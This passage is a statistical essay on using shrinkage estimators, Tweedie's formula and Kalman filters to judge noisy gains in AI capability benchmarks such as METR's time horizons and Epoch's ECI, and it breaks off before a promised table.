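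The subtraction can also give a negative number. If σ had been 4 in the example, the estimate of τ² would have been 12.5 − 16 = −3.5. Analysts then set τ to zero, which makes w zero and replaces every gain estimate with the average, 4. The test was too noisy to tell the five releases' gains apart, so these identical estimates are not evidence that the releases improved equally.

This happens often in small collections. Suppose τ and σ are really equal, so the correct weight is 0.5. With five independent gains, the subtraction gives zero or less about 26% of the time. This falls to about 11% with 11 gains and 3% with 21.

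Shrinking also helps less when the prior is uncertain. A formula from Efron and Hastie implies that, under a normal prior, the James–Stein estimator achieves (N − 3)/N of the error reduction possible if m and τ were known. That share is 85% with 20 gains and 40% with five.

Error bars should also reflect this uncertainty. The standard deviation σ√w treats the weight as known, which makes intervals too narrow, especially for the most surprising results. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* includes a correction that grows with the distance the estimate has moved. With the values from the baseball data, the corrected interval for a result three noise standard deviations from the prior mean is about twice as wide as the uncorrected one. Another solution is to give τ its own prior, based on other tests or earlier years, so that a few gains cannot push it to zero.

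### Tweedie's formula

The normal prior has a large effect on extreme results, because it makes the estimate keep the same share of every surprise, however large. Tweedie's formula avoids specifying a prior. Herbert Robbins published it in 1956 and credited it to the statistician M. K. Tweedie, and Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, studied it as a correction for the winner's curse. The estimate is

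y + σ² × (slope of log f at y)

where f is the density of the reported gains, or roughly how common gains of each size are. The formula still assumes normal noise with a known σ. Above the most common gain, f falls as y rises, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. The faster large gains become rare, the more it lowers them.

If the prior is normal, the reported gains are also normal, with variance τ² + σ². The slope of log f is −(y − m)/(τ² + σ²), and putting this into the formula gives m + w(y − m) again. Other priors can give very different results. For example, if the chance of a true gain falls exponentially with its size, the formula subtracts nearly the same number of points from every large gain instead of a fixed percentage.

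Efron and Hastie apply Tweedie's formula to a prostate study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in patients and controls. Most genes showed little or no difference. The largest result was 5.29, in units where σ = 1, and the formula reduced it to 4.03. A normal prior fitted to the same data would have reduced it to about 1.2, or 22% of its original size. Tweedie's formula reduced it far less because results above 5, although rare, were much more common than a normal curve would predict.

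To use the formula, an analyst has to estimate f. The usual method is to divide the range of results into bins of equal width, count the results in each bin and fit a smooth curve to the counts. This works with thousands of genes. With a dozen releases, the slope at the largest gain would depend on one or two data points and on the choice of curve. An analyst could pool gains from many tests, but only if a gain on one test is comparable to a gain on another.

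### When shrinkage corrects for selection

Efron and Hastie also tested whether Tweedie's formula removes the winner's curse. They simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 results each, with true values drawn from an exponential distribution, and looked at the 20 largest results in each dataset. These exceeded their true values by about one noise standard deviation on average, but after correction with the formula, the errors were centred on zero.

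With the right prior, a Bayesian estimate needs no further adjustment when a reader picks the largest result. The estimate is already the average true gain among all releases with that reported gain, and knowing that other releases scored lower does not change it. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* contrasts this approach with methods in genetics that correct each selected result on its own. An empirical Bayes estimate uses all the results, including those that nobody selected.

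Shrinkage works only if the prior describes every release that could have been selected. A prior estimated only from record-breaking releases would have too high a mean. The noise in the reported gains must also average zero before anyone selects among the releases. That condition fails when a developer privately tests several variants and publishes only the best score, so the weight formula won't correct the resulting inflation.

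Xu and colleagues chose a different correction for leaderboards, partly because empirical Bayes methods often assume a particular form for the prior. Their resampling method does not, and it allows models' results on the same task to be correlated. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the average inflation of the winning score from 1.41 points to 0.21. But it needs results for each task, while the weight formula needs only the gains and their standard errors. It also calculates an adjustment for each leaderboard rank and does not use earlier releases to judge how large a gain is plausible.

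### Uses on language models

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of empirical Bayes on language models in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They compared three estimates of a model's accuracy on benchmark topics with few questions: the raw score, a prediction from a regression that used results on other topics, and an empirical Bayes average of the two. The average gave the prediction more weight where the raw score was noisier. They estimated the prior variance by subtracting the noise variance, as above, and replaced negative estimates with zero.

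The main experiments used four small open models and 12 multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The researchers drew a small sample of questions, calculated all three estimates and compared them with the accuracy on the full dataset. They repeated this 1,000 times. On average, the empirical Bayes estimates had a mean squared error 30% lower than the raw scores and 20% lower than the regression estimates. Their 95% confidence intervals were 20% narrower than those for the raw scores, and most contained the true value at least 90% of the time.

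The advantage was smaller where there were more data, as the weight formula predicts. The median reduction in error across datasets, compared with the raw scores, was 19% with 10 questions per topic and 14% with 50. On text-generation tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, where most topics had plenty of questions, empirical Bayes did worse than the raw scores, with an error of 1.6 against 1.0 (in thousandths). The regression had an error of 19.5 on those tasks, so the weighting avoided most, but not all, of the added error from a bad prediction.

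These results support shrinkage for noisy AI test scores, but the conditions were more favourable than for gains between releases. Each dataset had at least 40 subgroups for estimating the prior, and the full dataset approximated the truth well. A developer may have only a handful of earlier releases, and each was a different model.

Later papers have used similar methods on other parts of AI evaluation. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools results within a subject area, so that topics with few observations depend more on the others. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) does the same across scoring criteria when correcting an AI judge's grades. With only five reference examples for one criterion, the correction is almost impossible to estimate without pooling. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic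 Beliefs* (2026) combines repeated AI forecasts of the same question and shrinks them toward the crowd's forecast or a base rate.

Shrinkage does not always help. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that James–Stein shrinkage toward the average forecast for a group of related questions did not meaningfully improve the forecasts' Brier score, a measure of squared error. A version that allowed for unequal noise did not meaningfully improve it either. One possible reason is that related questions can have very different answers, which would make the group average a poor estimate for any one question.

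### Whether shrinkage hides real breakthroughs

Critics can object that shrinkage is most likely to fail on the releases that matter most. If a new model is far better than its predecessors, pulling its gain toward an ordinary value makes the estimate worse. A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* supports this concern. Nine of the ten true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. The James–Stein estimator lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine ordinary values, but it nearly doubled the error for the outlier, from 1.08 to 2.04.

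Roberto Clemente, one of the 18 baseball players, is a similar case. Efron and Hastie simulated 1,000 early seasons with his true average set at .346, and the James–Stein estimate was too low in every one. They note that a baseball fan would have known Clemente had led the league over several previous years, and so would not have grouped him with 17 ordinary hitters. A reader with good independent reasons to expect a large gain, such as a major change in training, should likewise use a higher m or a wider τ.

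The objection is weaker when a large reported gain is the only evidence of a breakthrough. Shrinkage underestimates exceptional true gains, but a reader can't tell from the reported gains alone which releases had them. If the prior is right, the true gains of all releases with the same reported gain average to the shrunken value. Raising the estimate for all of them would reduce the error for the real breakthroughs but add more error in total for the others. The objection is stronger if the prior is wrong, particularly if very large true gains are more common than a normal distribution implies.

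The right estimate also depends on its purpose. Fogliato and colleagues warn that someone interested in only some of the subgroups should not try to minimise the average error over all of them. A low average error helps someone tracking AI progress across many releases. But someone deciding whether one release needs stronger safeguards may care much more about missing a real jump than about a false alarm, and should look at the upper end of the interval as well as the shrunken estimate.

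One compromise is to limit how far shrinkage can move any result. With a limit of one noise standard deviation, Clemente's estimated batting average in Efron's original data is .334 instead of .294, closer to his later average of .346. The limit reduces the total improvement from shrinkage by only about 10%.

When all gains have the same noise, shrinkage also preserves their order, so the largest reported gain stays the largest. The underestimate gets smaller with more measurements. Suppose m = 4, τ = 3 and σ = 3, and a release reports a gain of 10 points. The estimate is 7. If three more independent measurements leave the average at 10, the noise in that average falls to 1.5 points and the estimate rises to 8.8.

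## What to shrink toward: no change, the past trend or other tests

A shrunken gain equals m + w(y − m), where y is the measured gain, w is the weight it gets, and m is the prior mean. Any error in m therefore enters the estimate multiplied by 1 − w. On a precise test, w is close to 1 and the error hardly matters. METR's measurements of the strongest models are noisy enough that w can be around 0.2, in which case four-fifths of any error in m ends up in the estimate. A reader might set m to zero, to the gain that past progress would produce in the time since the previous release, or to the gain implied by the new release's results on other tests.

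### No change

Shrinking toward zero makes sense when most true effects are close to zero, as they were for the genes in the prostate study. For AI releases, it suits minor updates, where the main question is whether anything improved.

Major releases usually improve on their predecessors, so shrinking their gains toward zero underestimates those gains on average, and the errors add up. Between GPT-4 and o3, METR's horizon grew by 5.1 doublings, with a standard error of about 0.65. If that growth had come in five equal steps, each with w = 0.5, shrinking every step toward zero would give only 2.6 doublings in total. The direct measurement is almost four standard errors higher.

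### The past trend

The gain expected from the trend, in doublings, is the time between two releases divided by the doubling time. It depends heavily on the year from which the trend is measured. METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. For a release six months after its predecessor, these estimates imply gains of 0.9, 1.4 and 2.1 doublings. The estimate since 2023 has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, or 1.7 to 1.1 doublings in six months.

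The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days on its older set of tasks and 131 days on its newer set. The newer set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. An analyst should therefore take the trend and the gain from the same version of a test. ErnestScribbler's robustness check showed that the trend is a fairly stable target within one version.

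The trend should also exclude the release being assessed. Otherwise, an unusually high score raises the trend it is compared with and looks less surprising than it is. Bogaart and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing Claude Fable 5.2's ECI with the trend before GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model.

Elapsed time predicts a gain better when a release is compared with the same developer's previous one than with another developer's. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and METR originally measured their horizons at 173 and 289 minutes. The trend predicts less than a twentieth of a doubling in five days, but the reported difference was 0.74 doublings. Much of that difference could be real, because Anthropic had been working on its own models for months.

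### Other tests

A trend predicts the same gain for every release that arrives after the same interval, but other tests can show whether a particular release is unusually good. If a model's ECI rose by 10 points, Epoch AI's launch-time conversion of 5 points to a doubling would imply two doublings on METR's tasks.

The conversion is rough and may change over time. The other tests are also noisy and measure somewhat different skills, so τ has to include the typical error of the prediction. If a developer has trained a model to do well on popular tests, its scores on them may all be too high, and their agreement would then be weak evidence.

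An analyst can combine two predictions by weighting each by the inverse of its squared typical error. Suppose the trend predicts a gain of 1 doubling and is typically off by 0.8, while other tests predict 1.5 and are typically off by 0.4. The other tests get four times the trend's weight, and the combined target is 1.4 doublings. This weighting assumes that the two predictions have independent errors.

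### The Opus 4.5 comment

In December 2025, a forum commenter used a trend and other tests to argue that METR's 289-minute horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was too high. The commenter started with Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models, whose horizon had risen from 75 minutes for Sonnet 4 to 122 for Sonnet 4.5, or 0.70 doublings in 130 days. Opus 4.5 came out 186 days after Opus 4, which had a horizon of 86 minutes. At the Sonnet pace, the horizon would have doubled in that time, to about 172 minutes.

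The commenter then used the same method to calculate how far Opus 4.5 was ahead of schedule on several measures.

| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with the Sonnet pace |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.3 months ahead |
| SWE-bench | About a week behind |
| Average success rate on METR's tasks | 2.4 months ahead |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 1 month behind |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4.5 months ahead |

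The 50% horizon was the outlier. The commenter's best guess was that Opus 4.5 was really about one month ahead, and they proposed a horizon of 190 to 210 minutes. The main calculations can be reproduced from METR's published horizons, which put the 50% horizon 4.5 months ahead and give 193 minutes for a one-month lead.

The reasoning resembles shrinkage but is informal. The Sonnet pace comes from two noisy measurements. From METR's intervals, the gain of 0.70 doublings has a standard error of about 0.70 if the two errors are independent, so the true pace could easily be close to zero or twice the estimate. Three of the five measures also come from the same METR runs and share much of the same random error. The commenter did the modelling in a private session with GPT-5.2, and the comment doesn't include a typical error for the prediction, so the weight isn't based on a formula.

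With those errors, the comment becomes a standard calculation. The reported gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 was 1.75 doublings, and METR's intervals imply a σ of about 1.0. A lead of one month over the Sonnet pace gives m = 1.17. If such predictions are typically off by half a doubling, then τ = 0.5, w = 0.2 and the estimate is 1.28 doublings, or a horizon of 209 minutes. With τ = 1, the estimate would be 236 minutes. The upper end of the commenter's range therefore matches the formula's result for a fairly reliable prediction (τ = 0.5), while the lower end does not use METR's 50% horizon at all.

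The next table keeps τ at 0.5 and changes only the target. It uses METR's trends from its older set of tasks, which also produced the 289-minute figure.

| Target | Expected gain (doublings) | Shrunken gain (doublings) | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.35 | 110 minutes |
| Trend since 2019 (196 days) | 0.95 | 1.11 | 186 minutes |
| Trend since 2023 (165 days) | 1.13 | 1.25 | 205 minutes |
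| Other tests, as in the comment | 1.17 | 1.28 | 209 minutes |
| Trend since 2024 (109 days) | 1.71 | 1.71 | 282 minutes |

Opus 4.5's gain almost exactly matched the trend since 2024, but the comparison is partly circular because METR included Opus 4.5 when fitting that trend. Using the trend since 2023 instead still changes the estimate by 77 minutes.

The estimate of 110 minutes would have been higher if an analyst had chosen τ to suit the target of zero. True gains that average 1.17 doublings with a standard deviation of 0.5 are typically 1.27 doublings from zero. Using 1.27 for τ raises w to 0.62 and the estimate to 182 minutes. Estimating τ around a poor target thus limits the harm the target does, but it also gives the noisy measurement more weight than necessary.

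### How a bad target distorted METR's horizons

In the commenter's results, Opus 4.5 was far ahead on the 50% horizon but slightly behind on the 80% horizon. A curve that is too flat would produce this pattern. METR later found that its fitting code had made every curve slightly too flat, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

METR's curve has two parameters for each model. One is the 50% horizon, h, and the other is the slope, β, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

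log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

where t is the length of the task. As METR explains in its March 2026 research note, the code did not simply look for the values that best fitted the results. It also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which pulled each slope toward zero. A penalty of this kind is equivalent to a normal prior with a mean of zero. But a slope of zero would mean that a model succeeds equally often on one-minute and ten-hour tasks, which nobody expected.

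As a simplified example, suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, its success rate falls to 50% at 4 hours. If the penalty lowers the slope to 0.8 and the curve still passes through 80% at one hour, the success rate doesn't fall to 50% until 5.7 hours. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 15 minutes to about 11. The penalty therefore exaggerated the difference between weak and strong models. METR's correction on 3 March 2026 cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

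Even without the penalty, separate slopes are hard to estimate. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve flatter. METR tested this effect by changing Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

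METR then tried pulling the slopes toward their average instead of toward zero. It tested this by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, refitting the model's curve and predicting the missing results. Predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, and the best version gave every model the same slope. In the weight formula, the real differences between slopes were so small compared with the noise that the best value of w was zero.

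Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this in October 2026. They divided 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four, scoring the predictions in 12 ways. The shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of the 12 scores. METR had given each model its own flexible curve without improving its predictions, but Nguyen and Fithian's single shared flexible curve did better than straight lines with a shared slope.

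Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours under the standard method, which uses the model's own slope. With the shared slope it would be about 8 hours 20 minutes, working back from the noise-corrected figures in METR's note. The shared-slope estimate also depends less on errors in the human task times. Correcting for those errors reduced it by 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, and reduced the standard estimate by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

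In its index, the ECI, Epoch AI pulls the slopes of different tests toward a common value and lets the data determine how strongly. It gives each release's capability a wide, flat prior that ignores the release date. The published scores are therefore not shrunk toward a trend, so readers can apply one themselves without counting it twice. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, lists direct comparison between models as one of the method's advantages.

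### Why consecutive gains share an error

So far, each gain has been a separate measurement. But in a series of releases, every release except the first and last contributes to two gains. Suppose three releases have errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ in their measured horizons. The noise in the first gain is e₂ − e₁, and the noise in the second is e₃ − e₂.

If the errors are independent and each has variance s², the noise in each gain has variance 2s². The noise in the two gains has covariance −s², because they share only e₂, which has opposite signs in the two gains, so the correlation is −0.5. If the three errors are positively correlated because the releases attempted the same tasks, part of each error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If every pair of errors has the same correlation r, s² becomes s²(1 − r) in these formulas, and the correlation between the noise in the two gains is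 still −0.5.

Shrinking each gain separately ignores this correlation. Suppose that true gains average one doubling and vary independently, with τ² = 2s². The ordinary formula then gives w = 0.5 for every gain. But adding two consecutive gains cancels the error in the middle model's score, so their total should get a weight of τ²/(τ² + s²), or 0.67. Subtracting one gain from the other doubles that error, so their difference should get a weight of only τ²/(τ² + 3s²), or 0.4.

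| Reported gains | Shrunk separately | Shrunk together |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 0 | 1.5, then 0.5 | 1.4, then 0.6 |
| 2, then 2 | 1.5, then 1.5 | 1.67, then 1.67 |

When a large gain is followed by a small one, the middle release probably scored high by luck. Two large gains in a row are harder to explain by luck, because a lucky score for the middle release would have made the second gain smaller.

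Shrinking each gain separately causes a serious error over a long series. Suppose ten consecutive gains are all 2 doublings when the trend predicts 1. The total is 20 doublings, and it contains only the errors of the first and last measurements. With s = 0.5, its standard error is 0.7. Shrinking each gain separately reduces the total to 15 doublings, which makes the estimate of the last horizon too low by a factor of 32.

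### The Kalman filter

The usual remedy is to estimate the level of each release, here its horizon, and then subtract one level from another to get the gain. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, does this one release at a time. It keeps a current estimate of the level, a, and the variance of that estimate, P. For each new release it makes a forecast:

forecast level = a + m, with variance P + τ²

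It then compares the forecast with the measured level and keeps a share K of the surprise:

new level = forecast + K × (measured level − forecast)

K = (P + τ²)/(P + τ² + s²)

The new variance is (1 − K)(P + τ²). K has the same form as w but applies to the level rather than the gain. The forecast's uncertainty includes uncertainty about the previous release, so an imprecise earlier score has less influence on the filter's next forecast.

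As an invented example, let m be one doubling per release, τ² = 0.25 and s² = 0.5. The current estimate for release A is a horizon of 1 hour, with a variance of 0.25.

The forecast for release B is 2 hours, with a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. This makes K = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Evaluators measure B at 8 hours, two doublings above the forecast. The filter raises the forecast by half that gap, or one doubling, which puts B's estimated horizon at 4 hours. The variance falls back to 0.25.

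The forecast for release C is 8 hours, one doubling above the estimate for B, and K is again 0.5. Evaluators also measure C at 8 hours, which matches the forecast, so the estimate stays at 8 hours. Going by the measurements alone, B gained three doublings and C gained none. The filter estimates a gain of two doublings for B and one for C, because it discounted part of B's score.

If A's measured horizon was also 1 hour, shrinking the two gains separately would have given 1.4 and 0.8 doublings. Together, these gains would put C at 4.6 hours, even though evaluators measured both B and C at 8 hours.

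If C had instead scored 16 hours, the filter would have raised its estimate by half of the extra doubling, to 11.3 hours. That would also have made B's high score more credible. Smoothing, a second calculation that runs backwards through the releases, would raise the estimate for B from 4 hours to about 4.8.

### Uncertainty about the shape of the trend

The filter needs a value of m for each step, and even a long record may not be enough to determine it. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted several trends to METR's data with a Bayesian version of the models used in educational testing. The analysis estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty, and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

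Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. In the linear version, the time horizon doubles at a constant rate. In the quadratic version, the doubling speeds up. The power-law version can speed up or slow down, and the saturating version levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts were very different. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about six points. The table gives Moss's average dates for reaching two 50% horizons and the doubling time those dates imply.

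| Shape | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | Average doubling time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | 4.4 months |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | 2.7 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | 2.4 months |

The saturating trend almost never reached either horizon. Even the other three trends give expected gains ranging from 1.4 to 2.5 doublings over six months in that period. An analyst who considers the three equally likely should use their average, 2.0, as the prior mean and add the variance between their expected gains to the prior variance. If individual gains vary around each trend with a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined τ is 0.7. With σ = 1, this raises w from 0.20 to 0.33.

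The linear trend had a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats human task times as exact. Moss also tried a trend in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The data hardly changed the prior for that date, so they contained almost no information about it.

METR staff replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that a constant doubling time, or slightly faster growth, would probably fit the whole record best. When Moss added the older data, the shapes still fitted about equally well, but no single smooth trend fitted well because the record had a bend in it. METR had earlier defended an exponential trend because it fitted releases up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. That comparison rules out a steady increase in minutes, but it doesn't show whether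 doublings have since begun to speed up. METR (2026) agrees that a prominent model of AI timelines, which forecasts further ahead, is highly sensitive to exactly how much growth speeds up, and that there is little data on this.

Moss and METR's staff disagreed more about the 80% horizon. Moss estimated that METR's figures were about ten times too high, while a statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss's estimate of how much difficulty varies includes tasks whose lengths researchers only guessed, which may explain much of the gap. The dispute affects gains less, because Moss's adjustment shifts all the horizons by a similar factor.

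### Whether the old trend hides acceleration

If progress speeds up, new gains will look too large compared with the old trend, and shrinking them toward it will remove part of the real improvement as if it were luck. Cotra's January 2026 forecast, which started from the old trend, looked much too low within weeks.

The pace of progress has changed at least once before. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable share of spending on computing. Epoch AI also found that the best scores on its index rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

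A second acceleration may be under way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

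A reader can allow for acceleration by treating the trend's slope as uncertain. If the slope has a standard deviation of v doublings per release, the prior variance for the next gain rises from τ² to τ² + v², which puts more weight on the new measurement. A gain larger than forecast also raises the estimated slope, so the next forecast assumes a faster trend.

The Kalman filter can track the slope, or rate of change, alongside the level. *Methodological Details of Bayesian State-Space Models with Variable Selection* describes a model in which both can vary over time. In the earlier example, the expected gain was one doubling per release. Suppose the true gain is now two. The next table compares a filter that keeps the expected gain fixed at one doubling with a filter that updates it, starting with an uncertainty of v = 0.5. For simplicity, the measurements contain no error, although both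 filters still assume some. Horizons are in doublings above the starting level.

| Release | Measured horizon | Estimate with fixed slope | Estimate with uncertain slope | Updated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.25 | 3.59 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.13 | 5.66 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.06 | 7.73 | 1.71 |

With the fixed slope, the estimate falls further behind until it is one doubling too low, and it stays there no matter how many releases follow. With the uncertain slope, the estimate is only 0.27 doublings too low after four releases, and the gap is shrinking. The objection therefore applies strongly to a prior that never changes, but much less to one that is updated when results repeatedly differ from its predictions.

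Given several releases, the filter can also distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump, which raises the current level without changing the expected size of later gains. If the first release gained two doublings and every later one gained one, the estimated slope would rise to 1.24 after the second release and then begin to fall.

Anthropic's recent progress may combine a jump with a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of the company's models with different trend lines. dprkay had expected a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a moderate acceleration. METR's assessment counts against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before matched the data quite well. With so few releases after the jump, which explanation looks better still depends heavily on the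 prior.

METR's range for Anthropic's pace suggests how wide the prior should be. At the earlier pace of 14 ECI points a year, a release after six months would gain 7 points. At 1.3, 2 and 3 times that pace, it would gain 9, 14 and 21. If a reader treats 9 to 21 as a 90% interval, uncertainty about the slope alone has a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The intervals around ECI scores suggest a σ of about 2.6 points for a gain, so w would be 0.66 even if releases otherwise followed the trend exactly. A reader who accepts METR's range should therefore expect larger gains than before and also keep about two-thirds of any difference between the measured gain and the expected one.

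A large v makes the slope so flexible that a few lucky scores can look like the start of an acceleration, and the next forecast will be too high. A systematic error that grows with ability is worse, because it can raise the scores of one release after another. METR's slope penalty caused such an error by inflating the horizons of the strongest models, and a filter would have treated part of that inflation as faster progress.

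## What changes when noise grows with the gain

The weight formula so far has used one noise level, σ, for every gain. The simplest extension lets each gain have its own known noise level. *Group-Linear Empirical Bayes Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Normal Mean* (2015) formally defines this case as one where each measurement is normally distributed around its own true value, with its own known variance, and the aim is to minimize the average squared error. The variances often differ because the sample sizes are unequal.

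### A separate weight for each gain

If all the true gains come from the same prior, Bayes' rule can handle each gain separately. The earlier derivation still holds, with a different σ for each release i:

wᵢ = τ²/(τ² + σᵢ²)

Shrinkage can change the order of the gains when their noise is unequal, which it could not do when the noise was equal. Suppose m and τ are both 1 doubling. Release A has a reported gain of 3 doublings with σ = 2, and release B has a reported gain of 2 doublings with σ = 0.5. A's weight is 0.2 and B's is 0.8, so the estimates are 1.4 doublings for A and 1.8 for B. B probably improved more, although A had the larger reported gain.

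The formula assumes that the width of the error bar is unrelated to the true gain. That may be false for AI releases, because the strongest models are the hardest to measure and sometimes improved the most. A single prior mean for all releases would then be too low for the noisiest gains, whose estimates depend on it most.

### The gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

METR's measurements of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 show how much the individual weights matter. Both horizons should come from the same version of the data, but the earlier comparison of these two releases mixed versions. It used 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, from before METR corrected its curve fitting in March 2026, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which includes the correction. This gave a gain of 1.2 doublings. On corrected data, the horizons are about 4.9 and 12 hours, a gain of 1.29 doublings.

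Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. With a doubling time of 131 days, the trend predicts a gain of 0.58 doublings, so the surprise is 0.71. The table uses an assumed τ of 0.5, meaning that true gains typically differ from the trend by half a doubling.

| Assumed errors in the two horizons (doublings) | σ | w | Estimated gain | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
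| 0.54 and 0.93, independent | 1.07 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 8.0 hours |
| 0.54 and 0.93, with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 8.4 hours |
| 0.4 each, independent | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 9.1 hours |

The first row uses each release's own error, although the 0.54 for Opus 4.5 is approximate because it still comes from an uncorrected interval. The last row uses the typical error of earlier models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Applying that error to every release would keep more than twice as much of the surprise and add about an hour to the estimate.

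Assuming independent errors is too pessimistic, because the two models attempted largely the same tasks. In its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR says that the error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" for this reason. The correlation of 0.5 in the second row is a guess, but it moves the estimate in the right direction. In the same note, METR warns against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The weights support that advice, since with w = 0.18, a horizon measured 20% above the forecast should raise the estimate by only about 3%.

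METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided, and its lower side matters more because shrinkage pulls the estimate down. Using only that side gives a standard error of 0.60 doublings instead of 0.93, which raises the estimate to about 8.4 hours even if the errors are independent. Doubling τ to 1 has a larger effect, raising the first row's estimate from 8.0 hours to 9.2.

All these horizons come from adding a shrunken gain to Opus 4.5's measured horizon of 4.9 hours, as if that measurement were exact. But a surprisingly large gain is also evidence that Opus 4.5's true horizon was longer than measured. With the errors in the first row and no other information about Opus 4.5, a Kalman filter with smoothing raises the estimate for Opus 4.5 to 5.4 hours and puts Opus 4.6 at 8.9 hours. The best estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon is therefore 8.9 hours, while the estimated gain is still 0.71 doublings.

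### When σ depends on the reported gain

These calculations used a fixed σ for each release. If larger gains are noisier, an analyst might try setting σ to a fixed fraction b of the reported gain. With b = 0.5, the standard error would be 1 for a reported gain of 2 doublings and 4 for a reported gain of 8.

Putting σ = by into the weight formula, with a prior mean of zero, gives

estimate = y × τ²/(τ² + b²y²) = y/(1 + b²y²/τ²)

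For small gains the denominator is close to 1, and the estimate is close to the report. For large gains the denominator grows with the square of y while the numerator grows only with y, so the estimate shrinks toward zero. To find the turning point, differentiate with respect to y:

slope = (1 − b²y²/τ²)/(1 + b²y²/τ²)²

The estimate reaches its maximum of τ/(2b) when y = τ/b. Beyond that point, a larger reported gain produces a smaller estimate. With τ = 1 and b = 0.5, a report of 2 doublings gives the maximum estimate of 1.0. A report of 8 doublings gives 0.47, exactly the same as a report of half a doubling.

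Changing the prior mean doesn't solve the problem. With a prior mean of m, the estimate peaks at a reported gain of y = m + √(m² + τ²/b²), then falls back toward m as the reported gain increases. If m = 1 in the same example, a report of 3.2 doublings gives the highest estimate, 1.6, while a report of 8 gives 1.4.

The formula would give a developer whose model scored far above expectations less credit than one whose model scored slightly above them, which would be a strange way to judge AI progress. This happens because the formula estimates the size of the error from the measured gain, which already includes that error.

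### When σ depends on the true gain

A more plausible assumption is that releases with larger true gains are harder to measure, so that σ = bθ for a positive true gain θ. The noise level is now different for every possible true gain, and it has to stay inside Bayes' rule. With a prior mean of zero, the probability of each positive true gain is proportional to

(1/θ) × exp(−(y − θ)²/(2b²θ²) − θ²/(2τ²))

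The factor 1/θ is new. A normal curve with a larger standard deviation is lower as well as wider, so a very noisy release is less likely to produce any particular report. When σ was the same for every possible θ, this factor was constant and dropped out.

The most probable true gain, or mode, is where the slope of the logarithm of this expression is zero:

−1/θ + y(y − θ)/(b²θ³) − θ/τ² = 0

Multiplying by θ³ and rearranging gives

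y(y − θ)/b² = θ² + θ⁴/τ²

When y is very large, θ is much smaller than y, so the left side is close to y²/b². On the right side, θ⁴/τ² is much larger than θ². Setting y²/b² equal to θ⁴/τ² gives θ ≈ √(τy/b), so the estimate keeps rising, roughly with the square root of the reported gain. The next table compares the two approaches for τ = 1 and b = 0.5.

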